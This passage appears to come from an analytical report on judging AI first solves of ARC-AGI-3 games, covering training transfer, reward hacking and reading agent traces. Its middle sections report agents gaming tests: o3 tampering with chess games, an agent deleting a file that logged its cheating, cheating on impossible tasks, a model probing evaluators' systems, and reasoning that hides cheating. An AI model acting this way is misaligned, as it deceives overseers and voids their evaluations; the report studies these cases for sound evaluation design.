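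The models' play suggests that they were failing to learn from their mistakes. A player loses cards to "fatigue", and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also stuck to a few types of deck, although the playthroughs that don't count were an obvious chance to try others. A strategy guide helped them achieve 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and Epoch AI later found a larger effect with a more specific guide.

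Epoch AI's design separates a model's starting score from its rate of improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because their starting scores were higher. A developer can raise the starting score by training on similar games. Improvement over repeated play is much closer to what Chollet meant by skill acquisition, so assessors should report the two separately.

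Epoch AI concluded that models remain "fairly limited by their training distributions". That may be right, but the game is difficult as well as obscure, and there was no equally difficult familiar game for comparison. The results date from 1 July 2026, before Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether newer models have the same weakness.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and a model must choose the single best move in each. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. It also runs a very similar test with chess puzzles. If a new model improved much more at chess than at the mystery game, training on chess would be a likely reason. But outsiders cannot examine the positions or transcripts, so they have to trust Epoch AI's account of how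 similar the two tests are.

### What the 2026 competition implies

Entrants in the ARC Prize 2026 competition built their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so the results show how much targeted preparation can achieve. The games were hidden, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a limit of one GPU and nine hours, with no network access. Faisal reported that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. That score was slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness but too low for the $700,000 Grand Prize, which nobody claimed.

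The comparison with Astra is loose, because the two systems played different private games and the competition entries could run their own code. But the result still confirms that a high score on hidden games does not by itself demonstrate general ability, because a small team matched a leading commercial model with a system designed for this one test, using a computer that many laboratories could afford.

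The competition systems did not necessarily win through dense practice. An earlier Tufa Labs entry, "The Duck", won a mid-competition prize for the period ending on 30 June. ARC Prize described it as a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives more detail on another leading system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tested ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files.

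Frieder's system had no learned exploration policy and did not train on the test games. It learned each game's rules as it played. However, one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The preparation included a purpose-built harness and, in that submission, additional training.

The competition results cannot show how much of this would carry over to other tasks, but anyone can now test it because, as Faisal notes, the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Researchers could give Tufa Labs' system a set of discovery games in another format and compare it with the same language model in an ordinary coding agent. If the system's advantage disappeared, its preparation would have been specific to ARC-AGI-3. If most of the advantage remained, the system would be a more general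 game learner, whatever its original purpose.

### How far practice carries over

Controlled experiments can show what practice does, because the researchers know exactly what they trained on. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small language models by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were a shopping site, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Averaging their results over the five training runs for each model gives:

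| Model | Gain in the training environment | Gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +50.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters | +41.5 points | +3.4 points |

Training raised scores 12 to 15 times as much in the training environment as in others. Practice carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The effects on other environments were small on average and sometimes harmful. After training in the grid world, the larger model's shopping score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, while the smaller model's rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

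In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) also found that scores in unseen environments tended to fall as training raised scores in the practised one. Models did better in unseen environments after training in ones with more information to process and more planning to do. For example, training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model better for a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household did, although the household looks much more like the laboratory. An assessor therefore can't judge similarity from appearance alone.

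Training on many games at once seems to carry over more widely. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. Its accuracy on a separate set of reasoning problems rose from 56.04% to 63.48%. The same amount of training on mathematics raised it to 62.29%, and on code to 58.98%. The games' advantage over mathematics was small but statistically clear (95% interval 0.38 to 2.02 points). Changes on harder tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

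Other studies found transfer between tasks that seem less similar. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training on Snake and a rotation puzzle improved a model's results on unseen Atari games and on mathematics questions with pictures. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) reports that agents trained to search for facts about fictional worlds became better at real searches. The fictional facts were of no use in real searches, so the improvement must have come from better searching.

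Ning's explanation is plausible, because these studies suggest that practice would generally bring a large gain on the practised type of task and a smaller one elsewhere. But the studies used small models and, in most cases, narrow training. A frontier model trains on a far wider mixture, and Xi and colleagues found that mixing environments gave more consistent results. Their ratio of 12 or 15 to 1 should therefore not be applied to Opus 5.

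### Comparing gains at increasing distances

The best way to detect practice is to test successive models on several families of tasks that are increasingly different from the one the developer may have trained for. The nearest family would be new games in the ARC-AGI-3 format. The next would be rule-discovery games in another format, followed by obscure games of other genres, and finally tasks that are not games, such as learning to operate an undocumented program.

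Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when the starting scores differ, so it is better to compare the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A rise from 20% to 60% takes the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a sixfold increase. A rise from 5% to 24% also increases the odds sixfold, although it is only 19 points. The success rates below are invented.

| Family of tasks | Older model | Newer model | Increase in odds |
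|---|---|---|---|
| New games in the ARC-AGI-3 format | 20% | 60% | 6 times |
| Rule-discovery games in another format | 25% | 50% | 3 times |
| Obscure games of other genres | 25% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| Learning an undocumented program | 40% | 40% | None |

A steady decline like this would point towards practice. If the newer model had simply become better at exploring and reasoning, the pattern would probably be more even. For instance, a sixfold increase in the odds in the last row would have raised its score from 40% to 80%.

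Some families may respond more than others to any improvement, so the test needs an earlier pair of models for comparison, both trained before the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. If their gains declined just as steeply, practice on the format could not be the reason. A competition system would also be a useful check, because its builders are known to have prepared for ARC-AGI-3. If the test showed no decline for that system, it might be unable to detect practice.

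Researchers should rank the families by their distance from ARC-style games before they see the results. Since appearances mislead, they could train a small open model on ARC-style games and measure how much it improves on each family. The families where it improves least would be the most distant. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) similarly defines the "transfer value" of one game for another, based on how much training on the first increases an agent's abilities.

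*Continual-ARC* matched the difficulty of its new games to that of the public ones by checking that Kimi solved 28% of the levels in each set. If Kimi had already practised on games like the public ones, new games on which it did equally well would have to be inherently easier, and the comparison would understate the benefit of practice. Human players would provide a fairer standard, but no person has played the new games.

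The number of games also limits what such a test can detect. When the team reran Kimi through a different provider, it solved 27% of the levels in the new games and 33% in the public ones, a gap of about one standard error. With 25 games in each family, a difference of several points could easily be noise, so detecting a real difference would require more games in each family or a very large effect.

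Every model should use the same harness throughout, and the prompts should leave out the names of the benchmark and the games. Rodionov took this precaution with the public set but warned that a model may still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the natural pair to test for the July first solves. If Opus 5's lead shrank sharply from one family to the next, and the earlier pair of models showed no such decline, practice would be the most likely reason that Opus 5 beat those five games when Opus 4.8 had not.

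## Checking that the task was solved as intended

An agent can meet an environment's win condition without doing what the designers intended. Such a win may look more original than a legitimate one because nobody expected the method, including the designers, who would otherwise have blocked it. An assessor therefore has to check whether the first agent to beat an environment did the task as intended or exploited a flaw.

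### Three kinds of unintended solution

An unexpected legitimate solution achieves the task's real purpose in a way the designers did not foresee. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, give the example of a program that designed satellite antennas for NASA. The antennas looked like twisted coat hangers, but they outperformed antennas designed by people and eventually went to space.

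A loophole is a gap between the wording of a rule and its purpose. An agent that exploits one obeys the wording but gets a result that the rule's author meant to prevent.

An agent interferes with the checker when, instead of doing the task, it changes whatever determines whether it has won, such as a test file or the saved position of a game.

Three questions help to tell these apart.

| | Would the designer accept it on seeing it? | Does it survive when someone repairs the flaw? | Does it work outside this implementation? |
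|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected legitimate solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loophole | No | No | Yes, wherever the same rules apply |
| Interference with the checker | No | No | No |

A gap in an airline's policy exists whichever computer system the airline uses, whereas overwriting a saved chess position can only win a game that is stored on a computer.

An agent can also simply break a stated rule, and one run can combine several kinds of misbehaviour. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent based on OpenAI's o3 that was told to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, by working out every move by hand. Instead, it wrote a program that produced the full 255-move solution. The moves were correct, so the agent had broken a rule without faking the result. When the game's software detected the program and invalidated the puzzle, the agent interfered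 by trying to delete the file that recorded the cheating. Assessors should therefore classify individual actions rather than whole runs.

Players of ARC-AGI-3 learn the rules only from how the game responds, so if a bug lets a piece pass through a wall, they cannot know that the designer meant the wall to be solid. Using the bug is not dishonest, and a person might do the same. But the win would not show that the agent had learned the mechanic the level was built to test, which is what matters for a first solve.

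### One airline booking, three verdicts

Claude Opus 4.5 received three different verdicts for how it handled an airline booking in τ²-bench, a customer service test by the company Sierra. In the test, a model must follow a written policy while helping a simulated customer. The airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, and the model is supposed to refuse them.

Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin and allowed flight changes on tickets in higher cabins, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. In other cases, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this did not count as a modification.

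The benchmark's grading rubric counted the upgrade as a failure. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called it "insightful (and legitimate)", but conceded that similar cleverness could count as reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) in other contexts. In the model's system card, Anthropic described the same behaviour as exploiting a loophole, against the policy's apparent intent. The behaviour disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out every path to a modification.

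These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because each rests on a different standard. The rubric allowed only one outcome. The announcement judged the upgrade by the policy's wording and the customer's needs, while the system card also considered the policy's purpose.

The answers to the three questions support the system card's description, with some reservations. The trick would work at any airline with the same policy, and Opus 4.5 did not touch the grading, so this was not interference. It even lost points by helping the customer. It is less clear whether an airline would accept the upgrade, though it might, since the customer pays the difference in fare. But Anthropic also mentions an optional last step, moving the customer back to a cheaper cabin. An airline would be much less likely to accept that, because its restriction on cheap tickets would then have little effect.

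Opus 4.5 followed the clearer rule, but that does not show that the old rule already excluded the upgrade. An obedient model would follow an explicit ban even if it ruled out a legitimate solution. Repairing a rule is a fair test only if the designer establishes the rule's purpose independently of what the agent did.

The case also shows that a flawed test can hide an agent's ability. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks that addressed the loopholes and several other problems.

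| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good on the original tasks but were 10 points apart on the corrected ones. The loopholes cannot explain the whole change, because the corrections also fixed unrelated errors and Opus 4.1 gained 15 points. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

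### How often agents exploit flaws

Measured rates of hacking range from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. One of the highest comes from the chess experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research. They told agents to beat a powerful chess engine and gave them command-line access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs, while o1 and o3-mini never did.

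The hacks included changing the position, replacing the opponent with a weaker one and getting moves from a second copy of the engine. Moves from a second engine could win on any board, so the 88% does not measure only interference. The prompt did not forbid changing files, as one agent pointed out in its reasoning. Bondarenko and colleagues manually checked every run by a reasoning model, which was necessary because their LLM judges disagreed on up to a quarter of runs. But they tested only one task, and o3 had no realistic chance of winning it honestly.

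In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easier to identify by giving models coding tasks that have no honest solution. They changed the tests to contradict the task's written description and told the models to follow the description, so any pass had to be a cheat. To make sure of this on the larger tasks, they discarded any changed tests that the original correct code or the unmodified starting code would pass.

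On the larger tasks, from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one wrong expected value, it cheated in only 2.9%.

The prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated on the short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them with a loose prompt but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

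Forbidding cheating alone seems to do much less. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried several prompts on a task where o3 hacked in 80% of runs (results reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and was 95% when it asked for methods that the designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the rise could easily be chance. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* likely worked better partly because it gave models an acceptable way to stop. On the harder tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 flag a problem and quit reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.

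Anthropic's tests of its own models show how much the type of task matters. One set contains coding problems on which earlier models often cheated, and another contains impossible tasks.

| Model | Cheating-prone coding problems | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
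| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |

Opus 4.5 did not cheat on the difficult but solvable problems, but it cheated on more than half of the impossible ones. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat in an environment that no model has beaten.

If an agent's tendency to cheat stays the same, a win on a harder task is much more likely to be false. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass on half of the tasks it cannot solve honestly. If it can solve 80% of tasks honestly, it will pass another 10% by cheating, so one pass in nine will be false. If it can solve only 5% honestly, it will pass another 47.5% by cheating, so about nine passes in ten will be false.

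METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suggests that the difference may be because models could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder.

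A year later, cheating made METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol almost unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) obtained very different estimates depending on how it counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
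|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of Sol's ability. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Likewise, a first solve achieved by cheating should not count, but it does not show that the agent would have failed without the flaw it exploited.

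The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates in its cybersecurity tests, where agents search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by attacking systems outside the task or searching online for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and are minimum figures because the LLM monitor that counted them may have missed some.

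One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt caused no damage but triggered a security alert. This is another reason to confirm that an environment can be won before testing strong agents on it.

### Caps, hidden checks and human review

A score cap limits how much an exploit can raise an average. In ARC Prize Foundation's example, an exploit completes a 20-action level in two actions. Without a cap, its efficiency ratio of 10 would overwhelm the scores from the rest of the game. Even with a cap, the agent gets full credit for the level and moves on to the next one, so an exploit can still produce a false first solve.

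Hidden tests can catch an agent that has fitted its answer to the visible ones. Anthropic used them on the cheating-prone coding problems, where they flagged 7% of Opus 4.1's solutions, while a classifier that looked for cheating directly flagged 14%. Either the hidden tests missed half the cheating or the classifier raised false alarms. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods with human review and found that an LLM judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, while hidden tests added little.

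LLM judges do worse on complicated work. Zhong and colleagues found that their monitors detected 86–89% of cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. Asking the agent doesn't solve this, since the models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't reveal it either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. The agent's actions are better evidence, and an ARC-AGI-3 replay includes all of them.

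Reviewers can start with wins that look too good, as METR did on RE-Bench by reading runs with unusually high scores. In a comparison on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, high scores led reviewers to three cheating runs and an LLM monitor found four. Only two runs were on both lists, so each method missed cheating that the other caught. Reading every run on the affected tasks turned up many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

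In ARC-AGI-3, the equivalent warning sign is a very short win. The human baseline is no longer a useful threshold because GPT-6 Astra beat it on 96% of levels in one run, so reviewers would have to inspect nearly everything. It would be better to flag wins shorter than the fastest human's or the designer's best solution. A win in two actions on a 20-action level needs an explanation, though a win in ten may just be good play.

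Designers can also look for short exploits before release. If a game has six keys, there are only 36 sequences of two key presses, so the Foundation's random players would quickly find any that wins. Clicks are harder to check, because two clicks on a grid of 4,096 cells allow about 16.8 million combinations. Random play could easily miss the right pair, but a systematic search would take only about five hours at the game engine's target speed of 1,000 frames a second. Systematic search soon becomes impractical for longer exploits, which is one reason to keep human review.

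### Repairing the flaw and running the agent again

When a reviewer finds an exploit, the most informative next step is to repair the environment and test the agent again. A careful test has four steps:

1. The designer writes down what the flaw is and what the level was supposed to require.
2. The designer removes the flaw and changes nothing else. Recorded human wins that did not use the flaw should still work.
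3. A replay of the agent's original moves should now fail where it used the flaw.
4. The agent plays the repaired version from the start several times, and so do the older models.

The replays take little work for ARC-AGI-3 because its games are deterministic. The older models need new runs because they failed on the original version, and the repair may have made the game easier or harder.

If the agent now wins by using the intended mechanic, it has the relevant ability, and the new run can count as a first solve of the repaired game. If it keeps losing, the original win probably depended on the flaw. A few losses are not enough to show this, though, because an agent with a fairly high success rate can still lose a few times.

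An agent may find another flaw after developers repair the first. Rogero describes how agents looked for workarounds after the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI also discovered that models in training had been exploiting an internal software system. OpenAI removed the models' administrator access and patched the flaws, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Reviewers should therefore examine a win on a repaired environment as closely as a win on the original.

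METR prefers fixing the flaws that models exploit to penalising models when a monitor catches them cheating, because penalties during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A developer that has trained with such penalties may report fewer exploits even if its models cheat just as often.

The risk of interference also depends on what the harness lets the agent access. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model has no tools and can only send moves to the game, so it has little opportunity to alter the checker. The main concern there is a flaw in the game itself. The opportunity is greater in the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra could run its own code in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer. ARC Prize states that it saw no evidence of Astra trying to break out of the sandbox. That is reassuring about a particularly serious kind of misbehaviour, but the statement is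 a one-line footnote that doesn't explain how anyone checked, and it doesn't cover exploits within the games.

Interference is unlikely in Opus 5's five first solves because the model could act only through the game's controls. An exploit on a single level probably would not have been enough to finish a game, because later levels combine earlier mechanics, and an agent that had bypassed a mechanic on one level would usually need it on another. A flaw that affected every level could still have let the model finish a game. A reviewer could check for such a flaw by comparing Opus 5's public replays with the human recordings, starting with any level that the model finished in fewer moves than the fastest person.

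## Describing the agent's strategy and testing the description

After ruling out copied answers and exploits, an assessor describes the agent's strategy, which consists of the rules it acted on, the goal it pursued and the way it chose its moves. The trace of one game can run to hundreds of frames, so any description is a summary. It can be wrong because the assessor misreports the trace, or because the assessor accurately reports the agent's notes but those notes had little to do with how the agent chose its moves.

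### From a trace to a strategy

The assessor should write out the game's solution before opening the trace. Someone who starts with the trace will tend to adopt the agent's vocabulary and see insight wherever the agent's notes are confidently worded. The solution should list the rules and the goal of each level without prescribing a particular route, because an assessor who expects one route may mark an original approach as a mistake.

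For each rule, the reader then records when the agent first states the rule and first makes a move that depends on it. For each wrong rule, the reader also records when the agent drops it. The table shows part of this record for Claude Opus 4.7 in cd82, a game about turning a container and dipping it in paint. The examples come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| What the player has to work out | When Opus 4.7 worked it out |
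|---|---|
| One action turns the container | By step 4 |
| Another action dips or pours the paint | By step 6 |
| Turning the container before dipping it recreates the target pattern | Never |

Within six steps, Opus 4.7 had correctly described what both actions did, but it still scored 0%. A summary listing only the rules it stated would have made it look close to winning.

Even a correct and relevant note may not affect what an agent does. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 difficult episodes in which an agent's memory system had supplied the correct, up-to-date fact. The agent acted on it in only 30.

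Winning a level does not confirm the agent's theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character, because the level could be won despite that error. The second level required the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and Opus 4.7 never recovered.

Comparing several runs and several readers' descriptions helps catch mistakes. ARC Prize has published two accounts of Opus 4.7 on the first level of ar25 that are hard to reconcile. In May 2026, it wrote that the model had correctly understood the mirrored movement by step 4. In June, it wrote that the model had needed 136 actions of probing to get through the level and "never verbalized the rule". The accounts may describe different runs, or one reader may have been more generous than the other. Giving a run identifier and a frame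 number for every claim would let others check which explanation is right.

### ARC Prize's study of 160 runs

ARC Prize's May study is the most extensive published attempt to read ARC-AGI-3 traces systematically. It covered 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the public games, about three per game for each model. ARC Prize wrote a strategy for each game, then used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to compare the models' reasoning with it. It combined the findings across games for each model, compared the two models and had a person check the results.

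Three patterns of failure came up repeatedly:

- The model noticed what an action did but did not build a correct picture of the game from it. This was the most common pattern. In cn04, Opus 4.7 found the right way to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal.
- The model mistook the game for one it knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.
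- The model won a level without learning what had made it win, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59.

The two models also tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but struggled to commit to any. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

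This contrast is less well supported than the three patterns. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in ARC Prize's normal tests, so the study used separate runs in an "analysis mode" designed to draw out more explicit descriptions. A model that has to keep explaining how it interprets a game may well produce more interpretations. The traces also cannot directly explain GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43%, because that score came from different runs.

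The prompt can determine whether a model explains its actions. ARC Prize found that under its original prompt, GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of an action, and it changed the prompt in June partly for this reason. A missing explanation in a trace from before the change is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the idea.

The study is most useful as a list of mistakes to look for, because ARC Prize did not say how often each pattern occurred or how often its readers disagreed. Both models scored below 1%, so stronger models may fail in other ways.

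### Opus 5 and the reflection equation

The main published description of Claude Opus 5's strategy covers a single game, ar25 (Axis Reflect). ARC Prize used an LLM judge to analyze the model's transcript and shared the analysis with Anthropic. Opus 5 finished all eight levels in 294 actions and scored 100. The analysis described its defining strength as turning the visual puzzle into explicit algebra.

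Anthropic does not print the equation that Opus 5 used, but the standard one is easy to derive. In ar25, a piece and its mirror image move in opposite directions, and the mirror line lies halfway between them. If the piece is in column x, its image in column x′ and the mirror in column c, then (x + x′)/2 = c, which gives:

x′ = 2c − x

With the mirror in column 31, a piece in column 28 has its image in column 62 − 28 = 34, and both are three columns from the mirror. If the piece moves one column left, to 27, the image moves one column right, to 35.

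The player can also use the equation to plan moves. To put the image on a target in column 40, the player has to move the piece to column 62 − 40 = 22. From the second level on, the player can also move the mirror. The image shifts twice as far as the mirror does, so moving the mirror from column 31 to column 33 sends the image of a piece in column 28 from column 34 to column 38. A player who can calculate this doesn't have to use actions on trial and error.

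According to the judge, Opus 5 had derived a simple reflection equation by level 2 and extended it to two dimensions by level 8. With one mirror in column c and a second in row r, a piece at (x, y) has three images, at (2c − x, y), (x, 2r − y) and (2c − x, 2r − y). On level 8, Opus 5 divided 60 targets into mirrored quadrants and calculated where every piece should go before moving any. If the targets were spread evenly, each quadrant would contain 15, and the positions in one quadrant would determine those in the other three.

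The judge criticised Opus 5 for leaving theories untested on one level and for repetitive narration. But Opus 5 revised its understanding after failed attempts instead of repeating them. The judge concluded that "once the correct ontology is found, execution is extremely reliable."

Much of this account is specific enough to check against the public replay. If Opus 5 calculated every destination on level 8 in advance, its moves there should lead to those destinations with few detours. However, "by level 2" does not distinguish the frame where Opus 5 wrote the equation from the first move that depended on it. One successful game is also too little evidence for the conclusion about reliability. A random sample of games, including some that Opus 5 lost, would better show how it usually plays.

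### Astra's shorthand and tools

GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in a shorthand of its own, which ARC Prize described as precise and dense with information. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number after each verb is a mechanism's colour, and the number after "to" appears to be its new length, so "extend8 to3" would mean lengthening the colour-8 mechanism to 3.

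A note from another game, wa30, records the state of play as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the position of the player's character and "empty" means it is carrying nothing. A line like this contains far less data than a full frame, but it keeps information that a single frame may not show, such as the turn number.

Other notes give the position of each control. In s5i5, "14+=(59,11)" presumably means that a click on cell (59, 11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism. Anyone with the replay can check this by seeing what happened after Astra clicked there.

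In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game.

These programs are better evidence of a strategy than prose is, because an assessor can run them and check whether they produce Astra's moves. But they show what Astra could do with a code interpreter, and its notes in other runs may have played a different role.

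Astra's visible notes seem to leave out a good deal of its reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it had only its notes, and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserved its hidden reasoning. The stronger runs may therefore have succeeded partly because of reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. The shorthand is probably a better guide to Astra's play in the weaker Standard runs.

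### Deleting and corrupting the notes

The most direct way to test whether a note affects an agent's play is to remove it and let the agent continue. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues did this in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) with coding agents based on Opus 4.7. Each of 13 agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned goal. The harness reset each agent's context every hour, so its experience carried over only through its files.

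Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents specific tasks, such as building as many five-block towers as possible in an hour. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more. One agent had recorded this technique and built six towers on average. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its files, it built two, while its results on three other tasks stayed the same.

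Another agent had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump, which sends them higher, a technique the island's designers did not know was possible. With its notes intact, it landed a block on the island's highest point in 60 seconds, compared with 19 minutes when its notes did not mention the technique. Deleting a note can also help. One agent had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

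Each deletion affected the tasks one would expect, which is strong evidence that the notes mattered. However, the researchers edited only three selected agents and ran each version only five times per task. With five runs on each side, all the scores for one version would be higher than all the scores for the other by chance about once in 126 comparisons. That is convincing for a single planned comparison but less so when researchers make many.

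*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that use two kinds of memory from earlier tasks: full records of successful attempts and short written lessons. Removing or scrambling the full records usually made performance much worse, but corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols often made little difference.

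One of their systems used only written lessons. Its performance fell when the researchers removed the lessons section, but hardly changed when they kept the section and filled it with nonsense. This suggests that having some text there mattered more than what it said, although deletion alone would have suggested that the agent was using the lessons. Any deletion test therefore needs a control in which irrelevant text of about the same length replaces the deleted text.

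The two studies are compatible because the island notes contained specific techniques for an unfamiliar world, whereas many of the lessons that Zhao and colleagues tested were vague, and for some tasks the models already knew enough without them. Notes on an ARC-AGI-3 game are more like the island notes, since a model needs the rules of that game. But a general remark such as "look for symmetry" could be as unnecessary as the vague lessons.

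A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the agent may have the same information elsewhere. Fox and colleagues wiped GPT-5.5's working files before every call while it played the public games. Wiping the files lowered its score from 24.0% to 19.9% when it didn't have PRO-LONG's log of past moves, but barely changed the score when it did, from 41.2% to 40.7%. The agent could presumably work out what it had lost from the log. Before testing whether an agent depends on a note, an assessor should remove other copies of the same information, including moves that make the rule obvious.

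### Giving the notes to another model

If a description captures a strategy, another model should play better after reading it. Agno gave GPT-5.6's notes on the public games to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed 106 of the 183 levels when its run stopped, but measuring how much the notes helped requires a run of the same model without them.

Agno's notes came from earlier runs on the same games, so they could have included solutions to particular levels. To test whether notes convey a strategy, an assessor should give the second model only the notes from the early levels and see how it does on the later ones, where a rule would still help but a list of moves would not.

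*Lessons from Luck* (2026) used a more tightly controlled design to study whether chance results mislead agents. A model wrote a lesson about a decision whose outcome the researchers had assigned at random. Copies of the same model then read the same evidence but received different lessons. For ARC-AGI-3, several copies of one model could start from the same frame with the same record of moves, and only some would receive the note about reflection. Any consistent difference in play between the copies with the note and those without it would come from the note.

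### Predicting what happens next

A description should also predict things its author had not seen. One way to test this is to turn the description into a program and compare its output with the game. In the strictest of Rodionov's harnesses, the agent received a program that ran every recorded move through the agent's model of the game. After each move that did not end the attempt, the predicted picture had to match the real one in all 4,096 cells.

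If the model's predictions don't match the record, something in the model is wrong. A match shows only that the model fits what has happened so far. Suppose the mirror in ar25 has stayed in column 31 throughout the record. The rules x′ = 62 − x and x′ = 2c − x, where c is the mirror's column, would both reproduce every frame, but only the second would still work after the mirror moved.

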